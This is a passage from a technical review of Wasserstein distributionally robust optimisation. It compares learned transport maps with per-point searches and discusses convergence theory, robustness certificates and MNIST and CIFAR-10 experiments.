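stays above some positive constant. The loss 3θv − ½θ² has a = −1, b = 3 and c = 0. With s = 0.5 and γ = 1, the expression equals 2, so the condition holds even though the loss has no minimum in θ. The number of proximal updates is again of order ε⁻².

Both results assume that the relevant condition holds at every map the algorithm visits, which a user can't check in advance. The change in the order of play can also matter a great deal. Suppose there is one reading at 0, the loss is (v − θ)² and γ is 1. If the adversary goes first, the model answers any v with θ = v, so the adversary gains nothing by moving and stays at 0. Descent–ascent with small enough steps for v converges to v = θ = 0, which is a stationary point of both problems and has zero loss. But in the original problem, where the model goes first, an adversary facing θ = 0 can raise the loss by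 v² by moving to v, while the penalty is only ½v², so the penalised maximum is infinite.

### Convergence with a strong penalty

Zhu and colleagues instead limit γ so that the adversary's problem is strongly concave. Strong concavity is more complicated for distributions than for vectors, because there are several ways to move gradually from one distribution to another. In more than one dimension, the squared W2 distance from P isn't convex along the usual shortest paths between distributions.

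Generalised geodesics connect two distributions by interpolating between transport maps. If T₁ and T₂ are the optimal transport maps from P to the two distributions, the path consists of the pushforwards of P under (1 − t)T₁ + tT₂, for t from 0 to 1. If P is a standard normal distribution and the two maps shift it by 1 and by 3, the halfway point is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. An equal mixture of the two densities would also have mean 2, but its variance would be 2.

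The movement penalty is quadratic in the map, so it adds a downward curvature of 1/γ along these paths, while the loss adds an upward curvature of at most ρ. The adversary's objective is therefore strongly concave when γ < 1/ρ, the same limit as for a single proximal step.

Within that limit, repeated JKO steps approach the worst case exponentially fast for a fixed θ. The proof requires a step size s greater than 36/(1/γ − ρ), and each exact step then reduces the distance to the worst case by at least a factor of three. The river example converged with s = 1, although the formula requires about 7, so the requirement is stricter than necessary there. Zhu and colleagues used s = 5 in their two-dimensional experiment, where 1/γ was 0.02 and the theorem would require s to be above 1,800.

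The analysis of the double loop assumes that the loss is weakly convex in θ, changes at a limited rate with θ, is weakly concave in v and has an upper bound. The upper bound excludes the loss v² when v can take any value. Under these assumptions, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ subgradients in θ, which replace gradients where the loss has a corner, and ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) proximal steps.

Corners also make the slope a poor measure of progress. For example, |θ| has slope 1 at θ = 0.01, even though its minimum is at θ = 0. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the gradient of a smoothed version of the worst-case value. Smoothing |θ| with a unit quadratic penalty gives a gradient of only 0.01 at θ = 0.01. A small gradient of the smoothed function means that θ is near an almost stationary point of the original function, though θ itself may not be almost stationary.

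If the loss's gradient changes by at most L per unit and γ < 1/L, the number of gradients in θ falls to order ε⁻². Making ε ten times smaller multiplies that number by 100 instead of 10,000. This result also assumes that one bounded region contains the worst-case distributions for every θ. A normal reference distribution violates that assumption because the map moves its tails but doesn't cut them off.

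| Method | Main conditions | Order of the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, adversary fast | Smooth loss, Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | ε⁻² updates |
| Cheng and colleagues, model fast | Smooth loss, strong average convexity in θ at every visited map | ε⁻² updates |
| Cheng and colleagues, model fast with proximal map updates | Smooth loss, strong interaction between θ and v at every visited map | ε⁻² proximal updates |
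| Zhu and colleagues, double loop | γ < 1/ρ, weakly convex and Lipschitz loss in θ | ε⁻⁴ subgradients, ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) JKO steps |
| Zhu and colleagues, smooth double loop | γ < 1/L, smooth loss, bounded worst cases | ε⁻² gradients, ε⁻² log(1/ε) JKO steps |
| Zhu and colleagues, alternating | γ < 1/L, smooth loss, bounded worst cases | ε⁻² gradients, ε⁻² JKO steps |

The two methods can differ in computing time even with the same power of ε. A descent–ascent update takes one gradient step for the map, whereas a JKO step is itself an optimisation problem that may take many neural network updates to solve.

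### How far a stationary point can be from a solution

A stationary θ may be a poor local minimum, or not a minimum at all. None of the theorems bounds the gap between the worst-case loss at θ and the lowest possible worst-case loss.

The guarantee for the adversary is stronger when γ < 1/ρ or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds. The root-mean-square distance between T and the true worst-case map for that θ is then at most the size of the gradient in T divided by μ. Without such a condition, the gradient can be zero even when T is a very weak adversary, as in the earlier example with the loss 1 − cos v, where a search starting at 0 never moves.

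Some points can be badly wrong even when the average is good. For example, the root-mean-square gradient can be 0.01 while the gradient at one point in 10,000 is 1. These rare points hardly affect the training of θ, but they may be the ones an engineer is looking for in a stress test.

The theory of Cheng and colleagues also leaves out the neural network and the limited sample. It takes exact averages over the whole population P and lets T be any function whose average squared length is finite. A convergence result for the particles therefore does not bound the matching loss or the error of T_φ at a new point.

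Zhu and colleagues assume that every JKO step is accurate to within some tolerance, which has to cover imperfect training, the limits of the network and sampling error together. Reaching an ε-stationary point requires the tolerance to shrink in proportion to ε. They don't establish how large a network or how many data points this would take.

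## Does a learned transport map find the true, continuous worst case?

Training on a finite sample determines a transport map only at the sample points. If γ is below 1/ρ, where ρ bounds the upward curvature of the loss in v, a suitable network can still come close to the true worst case on new data, and a user can measure how close. For larger γ, the true map may be discontinuous, in which case no continuous network can reproduce it exactly.

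### What the data leave undecided

When P is the empirical distribution on x₁, …, xₙ, the map objective is an average over those points, so it depends on T only through the n values vᵢ = T(xᵢ). Xu and colleagues use this to show that optimising over all maps is the same as running n separate proximal steps. Any map that takes the resulting values at the data points is optimal, whatever its values elsewhere.

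In the river example, with readings −1, 0 and 2, loss v² and γ ≈ 0.140, the true map is T(x) = 1.387x. But for any number c, the map

$$T_c(x)=1.387x+c\,x(x+1)(x-2)$$

has the same values at the three readings and therefore the same objective. For a new reading of 1 metre, the true worst case is 1.39, while the map with c = 1 gives −0.61. A map that leaves every height except the three readings unchanged also has the highest possible objective, and it would be useless for stress tests.

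A real network can't represent every map, and training tends to find some maps sooner than others. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that neural networks "implicitly regularize" the solution towards a continuous density. Their theorems give conditions for optimality and don't cover this effect. FlowDRO produces a density because of its architecture. A smooth invertible flow turns any density into another density, so the result would have a density even if the true worst case had an atom.

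Xu and colleagues also list the need to sample as a drawback of the dual formula. If P has a density, a program usually has to replace the expectation over P with a sample average, which may take many points in high dimensions. Training a map uses the same kind of average, so it has the same problem.

### When the worst case keeps a density

Now suppose P has a density. Xu and colleagues assume the worst case has one too, but we can prove this for the penalised problem with a smooth loss.

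Recall that the starting point x of any worst-case point v follows directly from v:

$$x=S(v),\qquad S(v)=v-\gamma\,\nabla\ell(\theta,v).$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

$$\|S(v)-S(v')\|\le(1+\gamma L)\,\|v-v'\|.$$

A map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can't turn a set of zero volume into one of positive volume. If A is any set of zero volume, such as a point or a curve in the plane, then all the mass that the adversary sends to A starts in S(A), which also has zero volume and so has probability zero under P. The worst case therefore gives probability zero to every set of zero volume, which means it has a density.

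The argument holds only if the proximal step has a solution for almost every x, but γ doesn't have to be small. The solution doesn't have to be unique either, because every tied solution v leads back to the same x.

With a cap instead of a penalty, the argument works as long as the multiplier λ is positive. Let P be a standard normal distribution and let the loss be −v², which is smooth and highest at zero. If the W2 radius is 0.9, the worst case is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. If the radius is 1, the adversary can move all the mass to zero, so the best λ is zero and the worst case is a single atom.

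Even when the worst case has a density, it can put much of its probability very close to a single point. The loss −√(v² + 0.0001) is smooth but almost equal to −|v|. With a standard normal reference and γ = 0.5, its worst case has a density of about 20 at zero, compared with 0.4 for the reference, and puts 41% of its probability within 0.05 of zero.

### An atom from a continuous map

The loss −|v| itself, as in the earlier example, sends every point within γ of zero to exactly zero. With the same reference and γ = 0.5, this atom has probability

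$$\Pr(|x|\le0.5)\approx0.383 .$$

The smooth-loss argument fails here because the slope of −|v| jumps at zero, so many values of x can lead to v = 0.

Cheng and colleagues say the quadratic penalty keeps the map from collapsing, such as to a single worst-case point. In this example, more than a third of the mass collapses even with the penalty, so their separate assumption that the loss is smooth matters.

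The map in this example is continuous, and a network with two units of the max(0, ·) kind can represent it exactly:

$$T(x)=\max(0,\,x-0.5)-\max(0,\,-x-0.5).$$

An invertible flow can't produce this atom, because it must map different points to different points. It could replace the flat part of the map with a slope of 0.02, which spreads the atom over an interval about 0.02 wide. This lowers the objective by less than 0.001, so it would be hard to tell from the objective value whether the true worst case has an atom.

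### A gap that a continuous map must cross

If the loss is |v|, the adversary pushes points away from zero. With γ = 0.5, it moves every positive x to x + 0.5 and every negative x to x − 0.5. The worst-case distribution has a density, but no probability between −0.5 and 0.5.

No continuous map can turn a normal reference into this distribution. Its outputs would include values below −0.5 and above 0.5, so they would also include every value in between. By continuity, an interval of starting points would land inside the gap, and a normal distribution gives every interval positive probability.

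A steep map can come close. Consider maps that are linear near zero and agree with the true map further out:

| Slope at zero | Outputs inside the gap | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.7% | 1.015 |
| 51 | 0.8% | 1.047 |
| True map, with a jump | 0% | 1.048 |

With a slope of 2, the objective is only 3% too low, but a fifth of the generated samples lie where the true worst case has none. These samples also have the lowest losses, so they are poorly suited to a stress test.

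A smooth loss removes atoms from the penalised problem but doesn't remove gaps. With the earlier loss 1 − cos v and γ = 2, x = 0 has two equally good solutions, 1.90 and −1.90. The true map sends slightly positive x close to 1.90 and slightly negative x close to −1.90, so it jumps by about 3.8 at zero. Cheng and colleagues write that one would expect a reference with a continuous density to lead to a continuous worst-case map. This is true when γ is below 1/ρ, but this example doesn't meet that condition because ρ is 1 and γ is 2.

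Their matching loss can be especially harmful near a jump, because least squares averages conflicting targets. If two almost identical data points have particles at 1.90 and −1.90, a smooth network will tend to predict something near zero, which is the best case rather than the worst because 1 − cos v is smallest there. FlowDRO and the neural method of Zhu and colleagues maximise the loss directly and don't average targets this way, although a continuous network must still pass through the values in between.

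### A trained adversary gives a lower bound

For a fixed θ, no map can give a value above the true penalised worst case, so the value a trained network reaches is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The network may fall short because it can't represent the best map or because training stopped at a poor one.

If the adversary in the river example must shift all three readings by the same amount, her best shift at γ ≈ 0.140 is 0.13 metres, which raises the penalised value from 1.67 to 1.71. If she could move each reading freely, it would rise to 2.31. Someone who knew only the first result might conclude that changes in the data barely affect the model.

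Training θ can make the shortfall worse, because it minimises the loss against this particular adversary and so favours models whose weaknesses the adversary can't find. A low robust training loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone also checks the adversary.

### An upper bound from exact searches

Duality gives a bound in the other direction. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned it into a certificate for new data. Let P* be the distribution that produced the sample. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

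$$\max_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P^*)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)\ \le\ \lambda\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_v\big[\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x_i\|^2\big]+\varepsilon_n .$$

The inequality holds for every θ, δ and λ at once, so a user can train θ by any method, including a learned map, and then compute the certificate with n exact proximal steps. The ball is centred on the population distribution, so the certificate covers a continuous P* even though the computation uses only discrete data.

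The certificate is tightest when δ equals the root-mean-square distance that the training points move at the chosen λ. Without the term εₙ, the certificate for the river example with λ ≈ 3.58 is 3.21 at δ = 0.5, which equals the true worst case around the sample. At δ = 1 the same λ gives 5.89, while the true worst case is 5.25.

The right-hand side is correct only if every search finds its global maximum. If a search stops at a lower peak, the result is too small and may not be an upper bound. The guarantee therefore needs γ = 1/(2λ) to be below the earlier limit. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the maximum is NP-hard for networks built from max(0, ·) units, so they recommend smooth activations. They describe their method as a heuristic when the adversary's budget is large.

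Even their MNIST experiment met the condition only in part, because the search was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the penalty they used. They suggest checking for strong concavity using the curvature of the loss at each image. This check is approximate because a search may move to a point where the loss curves more. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, one simple fix is to count it as M for each of the remaining images, which raises the average by at most 0.02M.

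The sampling term εₙ is a larger obstacle. For a model with p parameters, it is of order √(p/n) under suitable conditions. For a classifier with 920,000 weights and 50,000 images, √(p/n) is about 4.3 before any constants, which is too large to usefully bound a loss between 0 and 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave εₙ out of their plotted certificates. The plotted certificate lies above the worst-case loss on test data and almost meets it near the radius reached in training.

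They also apply the dual formula directly to test data. This needs no εₙ, but it applies only to distributions near that test sample. It also covers ordinary adversarial attacks, in which every test point may move by up to δ.

A separate test set can also support a claim about the population. Suppose θ and λ were fixed before anyone looked at m test points, and the loss lies between 0 and M. By Hoeffding's inequality, adding

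$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2m}}$$

to the test certificate gives a bound around P* that holds with probability at least 1 − η. With 10,000 test points and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.012M, however many parameters the model has.

A learned map can save the searches. Let h be the proximal objective for one x, and suppose γ < 1/ρ, so that h is strongly concave. At the map's output T(x), the highest possible value of h is at most

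$$h(T(x))+\frac{\|\nabla h(T(x))\|^2}{2(1/\gamma-\rho)} .$$

Averaging h(T(x)) gives the lower bound, and averaging the whole expression gives an upper bound. With ρ = 2, γ = 0.25 and gradients of length 0.1, the bounds differ by only 0.0025. The upper bound requires a reliable value for ρ, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

### Can a smooth network estimate the population map?

Supporters of continuous methods can reply that the data are only a sample from a population with a density. The aim is then to estimate the population's transport map rather than to solve the sample problem exactly, and a network that interpolates smoothly may do this well.

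There is a good argument for this when γ < 1/ρ. Let T* be the true worst-case map and let e be the amount by which T falls short of the best population objective. Strong concavity implies that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|T(x)-T^*(x)\|^2\le\frac{2e}{1/\gamma-\rho}.$$

A map with a nearly optimal objective is therefore nearly correct. *Learning Proximal Operators to Discover Multiple Optima* (2022) proves a similar result for networks that learn proximal steps, with the error measured on the training data. It also shows that training converges for some networks whose size grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

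For new data, a standard argument splits e into three parts: the shortfall of the best map the network can represent, the shortfall from incomplete training, and the error from using a finite sample. This last part is at most twice the largest difference, over all maps the network can represent, between the average objective on the sample and on the population. If the three parts are 0.005, 0 and 0.02, with ρ = 2 and γ = 0.25, the root-mean-square error of the map is at most 0.16.

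The sampling part is small only if the choice of network rules out wild behaviour between data points. A network that could represent every T_c in the river example would have no useful bound. Limiting the slope helps, but not much in high dimensions. If T* has slope at most K and the network has slope at most K′, their difference changes by at most (K + K′)r over a distance r. This is therefore the largest possible error at a distance r from the nearest training point, if the network is exact there. Cheng and colleagues train their digit map on 1,000 points in 32 dimensions. If the data fill all 32 dimensions, halving the typical r takes about four billion times as many points. A map with a simpler structure needs far fewer. For instance, two readings determine the river map if the user knows it is a straight line.

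Several papers from 2026 study related questions:

- *The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* (2026) asks how many samples it takes to learn a map from one distribution to another. Under stability assumptions, learning any valid map is as hard as learning the optimal one. The resulting lower bounds cover flow matching and diffusion models when the user judges them as transport maps.
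- *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (2026) uses a kernel estimate of an optimal transport map in one dimension, whose error shrinks like 1/√m with m samples. It notes that optimal transport maps generally have no limit on their slope.
- *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) discusses worst-case maps directly. Its guarantee concerns optimisation over maps for a reference with a density, and it observes that practical implementations often use particles.

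Neither these results nor the convergence theorems in the previous section bound the error that a worst-case map trained on n samples makes at new points.

The lower bounds for general transport maps don't carry over directly to worst-case maps, which are easier to learn in one respect. Someone estimating a map between two unknown populations can't observe the correct destination of any point, but in DRO a search can compute T*(x) for any x, whatever P is. The user can therefore create more training examples by running searches from artificial starting points, and P only determines where the map needs to be accurate.

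The sample still affects θ, and an error in θ changes the map. Under the smoothness and Polyak–Łojasiewicz assumptions of Cheng and colleagues, a change in θ changes the worst-case map by at most κ times as much, where κ is the condition number in their convergence rate. For the loss (v − θ)² with γ = 0.25, the map is T*(x) = 2x − θ, so an error of 0.1 in θ moves every worst-case point by 0.1, while the general bound, with κ = 4, allows up to 0.4.

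Users can measure a particular map's accuracy on data not used in training. For γ < 1/ρ, they can run an exact search from each held-out point and average the squared distances between the results and the map's outputs. If no squared distance can exceed B, then with 10,000 points the population average is at most 0.012B above the measured one, with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so checking a map can take far less data than proving in advance that training will find a good one.

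## What have experiments with learned transport maps shown?

Learned transport maps can find damaging perturbations, but they have not replaced running a separate search for each data point. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on features of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the searches produced more robust classifiers. The map was more useful for supplying starting points for the searches. Earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues had favoured maps, but they compared them with methods that were poorly matched or possibly too weak.

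In most of the image experiments, a network called an autoencoder first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its code. The adversary moves the code instead of the pixels, and the autoencoder then reconstructs an image from the moved code. Cheng and colleagues argue that distances between codes are more meaningful than distances between pixels. The codes also have far fewer dimensions, which makes the adversary's problem easier.

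| Experiment | Data | Dimensions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, digits 0 and 8 | 200 or 500 images | 16 | Linear program with n² variables |
| Xu and colleagues, attack | CIFAR-10 images | 192 | Standard attacks on single images |
| Cheng and colleagues, regression | 200 points | 2 | A full search at each update |
| Cheng and colleagues, digits | 1,000 images | 32 | Nearest training images, by eye |
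| Cheng and colleagues, photographs | 2,000 images | 256 | By eye |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian mixture | 1,000 new points per class at each iteration | 2 | Particles, and maps without the proximal term |
| Zhu and colleagues, photographs | Batches of 500 feature vectors | 768 | Particles and ERM |

### A comparison with the discrete worst case

Xu and colleagues tested FlowDRO against the linear program with n² variables on images of handwritten 0s and 8s. A small network had already learned to tell the two digits apart with 99% accuracy. Xu and colleagues used each method to move the images' 16-number codes, then measured the network's loss and accuracy on the decoded images. FlowDRO worsened the network's performance more than the linear program did, at the same or a smaller W2 distance from the original data, with both 200 and 500 images.

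But the two methods have different objectives. The linear program, designed for robust hypothesis testing, maximises the overlap between the two classes without reference to the network under attack, whereas FlowDRO maximises that network's loss.

The choice of distance also favours FlowDRO. The program limits the W1 distance, but the comparison uses W2, which penalises long moves more heavily. The program can send mass only to other training points, so it has to make long moves. In the earlier example with samples at 0 and 4, this restriction halved the overlap that the adversary could reach within a W2 radius of 1.

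Xu and colleagues smoothed the program's solution with a Gaussian kernel so that they could sample from it. The smoothing moved the codes again, in random directions unrelated to the network's weaknesses.

A better test of discreteness would run a proximal step from each of the same 500 codes, against the same network. This would require only a small computation, with 500 independent searches over 16 numbers each. The resulting worst case would be just as discrete as the program's, but it would attack the right network, and each search could end at any point. The published comparison shows that FlowDRO beats one discrete method at a task for which that method wasn't designed. It used at most 500 images, so it is also weak evidence about performance on large datasets.

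### Attacks on a fixed classifier

Xu and colleagues used a three-block flow to attack VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They compared the flow with projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used attack that takes repeated gradient steps from an image and pulls it back whenever it has moved too far. One version of PGD limits the overall length of the change (ℓ2), and the other limits the change to any single value in the image (ℓ∞). All the attacks had the same mean squared change per image.

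| | Clean images | FlowDRO | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Average loss | 2.03 | 32.32 | 6.22 | 10.51 |

FlowDRO was clearly the strongest of the three, but part of its advantage comes from a looser limit on how far it can move images. PGD has a separate limit for each image, whereas FlowDRO has to match PGD only on average, so it can move some images further and others less. Suppose half the images need a move of length 1 to change the classifier's answer and the other half need a move of length 3. An attack that can move each image by at most 0.9 changes no answers. An attack limited only to the same mean squared move, 0.81, can change the answers for the whole first half, because moving those images by 1 and leaving the rest in place gives a mean squared move of only 0.5.

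Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the worst distribution in a W2 ball raises the expected loss at least as much as the best attack that moves each image by no more than the ball's radius. The proof concerns the exact worst case, so it holds whether a flow or separate searches find it. Separate proximal steps also share the budget across images, so they would have been a closer match for FlowDRO than PGD was.

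The ℓ2 attack also looks weaker than it should be. The two attacks' changes had the same average size, so if the ℓ∞ changes have similar lengths from image to image, the ℓ2 attack could have made almost the same ones. It should then do about as well or better, yet it left the network with 61% accuracy, compared with 42% under the ℓ∞ attack. Its search probably missed much stronger attacks that the limit allowed.

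The autoencoder may also lower accuracy, because encoding and decoding an image changes it slightly even if the flow doesn't change the code. The reported figures don't separate this effect from the effect of the flow.

Xu and colleagues also followed individual MNIST digits as a flow moved them to fool another network. In a two-dimensional picture of the codes, the flow mostly pushed digits from the edge of one class into a neighbouring class. In the images, most of the visible change was in the digit's strokes rather than the background. Both patterns make sense for an adversary penalised for movement, since digits near a boundary need to move least to cross it. Separate searches with the same penalty would favour the same changes, so the pictures illustrate the adversary's objective more than any benefit of using a flow.

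### Hiding digits from a classifier

The privacy experiments use the same kind of attack to disguise the images that a database releases. A trained classifier stands in for an observer who tries to identify the digit in each altered image. Xu and colleagues compared their flow with Gaussian and Laplace noise of the same average size. The noise only blurred the digits slightly, while the flow could turn a 0 into something like an 8, and the classifier made many more errors on the flow's images.

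In a second version, the database held nine digits from nine different classes and released their average, and the observer had to name the missing digit. The flow again caused more errors than either kind of noise.

The paper reports each method's false-negative and false-positive rates, averaged over the ten digits. With equal numbers of each digit, the average false-negative rate is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, and the average false-positive rate is always one ninth of that share. The agreement between the two rates is therefore not additional evidence.

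More importantly, fooling one classifier is different from protecting privacy. Differential privacy, the usual formal standard, requires a random release mechanism M. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set A of possible outputs, it requires

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\ \le\ e^{a}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+b,$$

where a and b are small constants. A trained flow is not random. If D and D′ lead to different released images, we can let A contain only the image released for D. The left side is then 1 and the first term on the right is 0, so b must be at least 1, which is no protection at all.

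An observer who obtained the flow could also try to run it backwards, because flows are invertible, or train a new classifier on altered images. Random noise reduces the fixed classifier's accuracy less than the flow does, but a mechanism that adds enough noise can meet the formal standard. Xu and colleagues leave a formal guarantee for their method to future work.

### How much a single loop saves

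Cheng and colleagues' regression experiment tests a narrower claim, that the adversary doesn't need to finish its search before each update of the model. They fitted a nonlinear regression model to 200 points in the plane, once with descent–ascent and once with the double loop, which searched with BFGS, a close relative of L-BFGS. Both methods started from the same position and stopped when the gradients for θ and for the particles fell below 0.00001. They reached the same solution.

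With γ = 0.5, descent–ascent needed 751 updates and the double loop needed 752, but descent–ascent computed the particles' gradients 30% fewer times (751 versus 1,078). With γ = 1, the methods needed 640 and 643 updates, and the double loop again computed more gradients.

The saving is modest because the double loop started each search from the particle's previous position. Early searches took up to eight gradients, but later ones took about one on average, so the double loop gradually became nearly a single loop.

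The step sizes mattered more than the choice of method. Those runs used a step size of 0.2 for θ and 0.4 for the particles. When Cheng and colleagues swapped the two values, descent–ascent converged in 373 updates at γ = 0.5, about half as many as before. A larger step for θ might have helped the double loop just as much.

Both methods in this comparison store and move 200 points and neither uses a transport network, so both are discrete. The result concerns how to schedule the updates.

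### Maps applied to new images

Cheng and colleagues trained transport networks in their image experiments. For MNIST, they trained an autoencoder on all 60,000 training images, then used 1,000 of these for robust training with γ = 8. For CIFAR-10, they trained the autoencoder on 50,000 images and used 200 from each of the ten classes for robust training.

In the MNIST runs, the gradients for the classifier and the particles fell steadily with batches of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 images. The network's error in reproducing the particles fell at about the same pace, which supports training the network alongside them. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, sped up convergence. The CIFAR-10 curves looked similar. These runs used equal step sizes for the classifier and the particles, although the convergence theorems require one to be much smaller than the other. The method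 may therefore work in practice with a wider range of step sizes than the theorems cover.

The evidence about new images is much more limited. Cheng and colleagues applied the MNIST map to test digits and drew the images along the path from each digit to its worst-case counterpart. For comparison, they drew the path that the particle method had found for the nearest training digit. Because the two paths looked alike, they judged that the map generalised.

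A much cruder method, with no network, would also pass this test. It would find the training digit nearest to each test digit and move the test digit by the same distance and in the same direction as that training digit's particle. Its paths would also resemble those of the nearest training digits. The displayed digits are also atypical, because each had the largest change in pixel values among the test images of its class.

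A stronger test would run a search from each test digit and compare the loss it reaches with the loss at the map's output. This would give one number for the whole test set and show whether the map finds the worst cases or only plausible deformations. The two are hard to tell apart by eye because the decoder was trained to produce realistic digits from a wide range of codes.

The small samples also limit what the experiments show about scaling. Training for 20,000 batches of 500 images means 10,000 passes over the 1,000 digits, or 5,000 passes over the 2,000 photographs. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images also needed 5,000 passes, the particles would need 250 million updates instead of ten million. Larger datasets may need fewer passes, but these experiments don't test that.

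### What the proximal term does

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a penalty on sudden changes makes a map easier to train. In their two-dimensional problem, one class follows a standard normal distribution, and the other forms small clusters on a 5 × 5 grid, spaced five units apart. The classifier has to distinguish the two classes, and the adversary can move only points in the first.

The program draws 1,000 new points from each class at each of its 10,000 iterations, so the reference distribution is continuous, unlike in the experiments with a fixed set of images. The adversary has γ = 50, which puts only a small penalty on long moves. The program trains the map for 5, 10 or 15 steps per iteration, with or without the proximal term. The table gives the range of final results across the three step counts, with each result averaged over three runs.

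| | With proximal term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the classifier | 0.085–0.107 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Gradient for the moved points | 0.0050–0.0067 | 0.010–0.049 |

The classifier gradient in the worst setting with the term was about a fifth of that in the best setting without it. The gradients in the second row can be compared with the penalty, which at γ = 50 pulls each point back with a force of 0.02 per unit moved. A gradient of 0.005 therefore equals the pull on a point moved a quarter of a unit, and one of 0.049 equals the pull on a point moved about 2.5 units, half the distance between clusters.

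Small gradients can also occur at a poor local peak, so plots of the moved points are useful further evidence. With five training steps and the proximal term, the map moved points towards the other class's clusters, much as the particle methods did. Without the proximal term, the map's moves were less similar to those of the particle methods.

The term was strong in this experiment, where its step size of s = 5 penalised a change from the previous map ten times as heavily as the same squared distance from the reference. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the map change more slowly, which a lower learning rate could also do. All the maps in the comparison used the same learning rate.

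### Maps against particles in robust training

For someone training a classifier, the most useful comparison is between two adversaries, a learned map and a set of separate searches. Xu and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using the method of Sinha and co-authors for the searches. They trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with all ten classes and with two chosen at random, and then attacked the test images with PGD. They set γ = 5 for both adversaries and adjusted the number of search steps so that the training times matched.

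The classifiers trained against a map made fewer errors than those trained against the searches in nearly every case. The difference was large for stronger attacks. It was slight for attacks smaller than 0.2 times the typical size of an image, apart from one CIFAR-10 case in which those trained against the searches did better.

Zhu and colleagues later pointed out that the original method multiplies the proximal objective by γ before taking gradient steps, but the 2023 paper's searches did not. The multiplication doesn't change the solution, but with the same step size it makes each step γ times as long. If the loss is linear, γ is 5 and the search takes 15 steps of size 0.1, it covers 79% of the distance to the worst-case point with the multiplication and only 26% without it. How much this affected the 2023 results depends on the step sizes, but a search that stops well short of that point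 is a weak adversary, and training against one gives a less robust classifier.

In their own experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the original scaling. A fixed vision transformer, a type of image network, turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into 768 features, and the adversary moved these features. They trained classifiers in five ways: with no adversary, with 15 gradient steps per point, with L-BFGS searches, with a transport map alone, and with L-BFGS searches that started from the map's output. They tried γ from 1 to 1,000 and repeated each run five times. They tested the classifiers on features attacked with 50 steps of PGD and, separately, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test photographs degraded by blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions.

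Both kinds of search consistently gave better results than the map alone on both tests. When the map only supplied starting points for a search, the results at the best values of γ came within 0.7 percentage points of the searches alone on the PGD test and roughly equalled them on the degraded photographs. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 98%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that maps are most useful here as "amortized warm starts" for particle methods.

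This reverses the ranking from 2023, although the experiments differ in their networks, data representation and training schedules. The newer result deserves more weight because its searches follow the original method more closely and include a stronger solver. It is also harder to attribute to a preference for discrete methods, since both papers propose continuous ones.

More training or a proximal term might narrow the gap. The map had only three training steps per iteration, and the CIFAR-10 runs left out the proximal term, which had helped in two dimensions. The PGD test is somewhat artificial because it changes features directly, and some of the attacked features may not correspond to any photograph. The degraded photographs avoid this problem, and the map alone was weaker on those too.

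Starting L-BFGS from the map's output reduced both its iterations and its evaluations of the loss and gradient. Zhu and colleagues measured this saving at γ = 1,000, where the penalty is weakest and the points can move furthest. Their count leaves out the training of the map. If computation is counted as in the earlier break-even calculation, three training steps and one forward pass through the map take about as much computation as eight gradient evaluations per point. During robust training, the map therefore has to save more than eight evaluations per search to reduce the total computation.

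For training images, another option that adds no computation is to start each search where the previous search for that image ended. In the regression experiment, this reduced the average search to about one gradient. A map is more useful for new images, which have no previous search to continue from.

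## What changes when a generative model or a fitted density defines the ambiguity set?

In the transport-map methods, a network computes the adversary's choice of distribution but doesn't define the ambiguity set. Other methods restrict the set itself to distributions that a given parametric model can produce. If the model has learned what real data look like, the adversary's choices should look realistic too. But she can't choose a real danger that the model can't produce, however large her budget.

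Suppose the town fits a normal distribution to its river readings of −1, 0 and 2 metres. The fit has mean 0.33 and standard deviation 1.25, and gives a 1.6% chance of reaching the 3-metre flood wall. The adversary may choose any normal distribution whose average log-likelihood on the readings is within 0.1 of the best fit's. She picks a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 1.65, which raises the chance of a flood to 8.8%. If she could only reweight the readings, the chance would be zero, because none of them reaches 3 metres.

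A limit on likelihood is an older idea. Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013), in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, kept only distributions that give the observed data at least a certain likelihood, to rule out unrealistic ones. In the river example, though, it is mainly the restriction to normal distributions that rules these out. Without it, the adversary could multiply the probability of every reading by 1 − a and put the remaining share a anywhere. The average log-likelihood would fall by −log(1 − a), so a limit of 0.1 on that fall would let her put 9.5% of the probability on a river level of one kilometre.

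### The neural adversary

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural generative model as the adversary of text classifiers. Their method, P-DRO, limits the adversary's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution. They relaxed this constraint because it made large generators difficult to train with gradients. Choosing the training settings was also hard without data from the shifted distribution. To choose them, they used the adversaries learned in different runs to judge which of two classifiers was more robust, as Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes. P-DRO produced more robust models than comparable baselines on toy problems and realistic language tasks.

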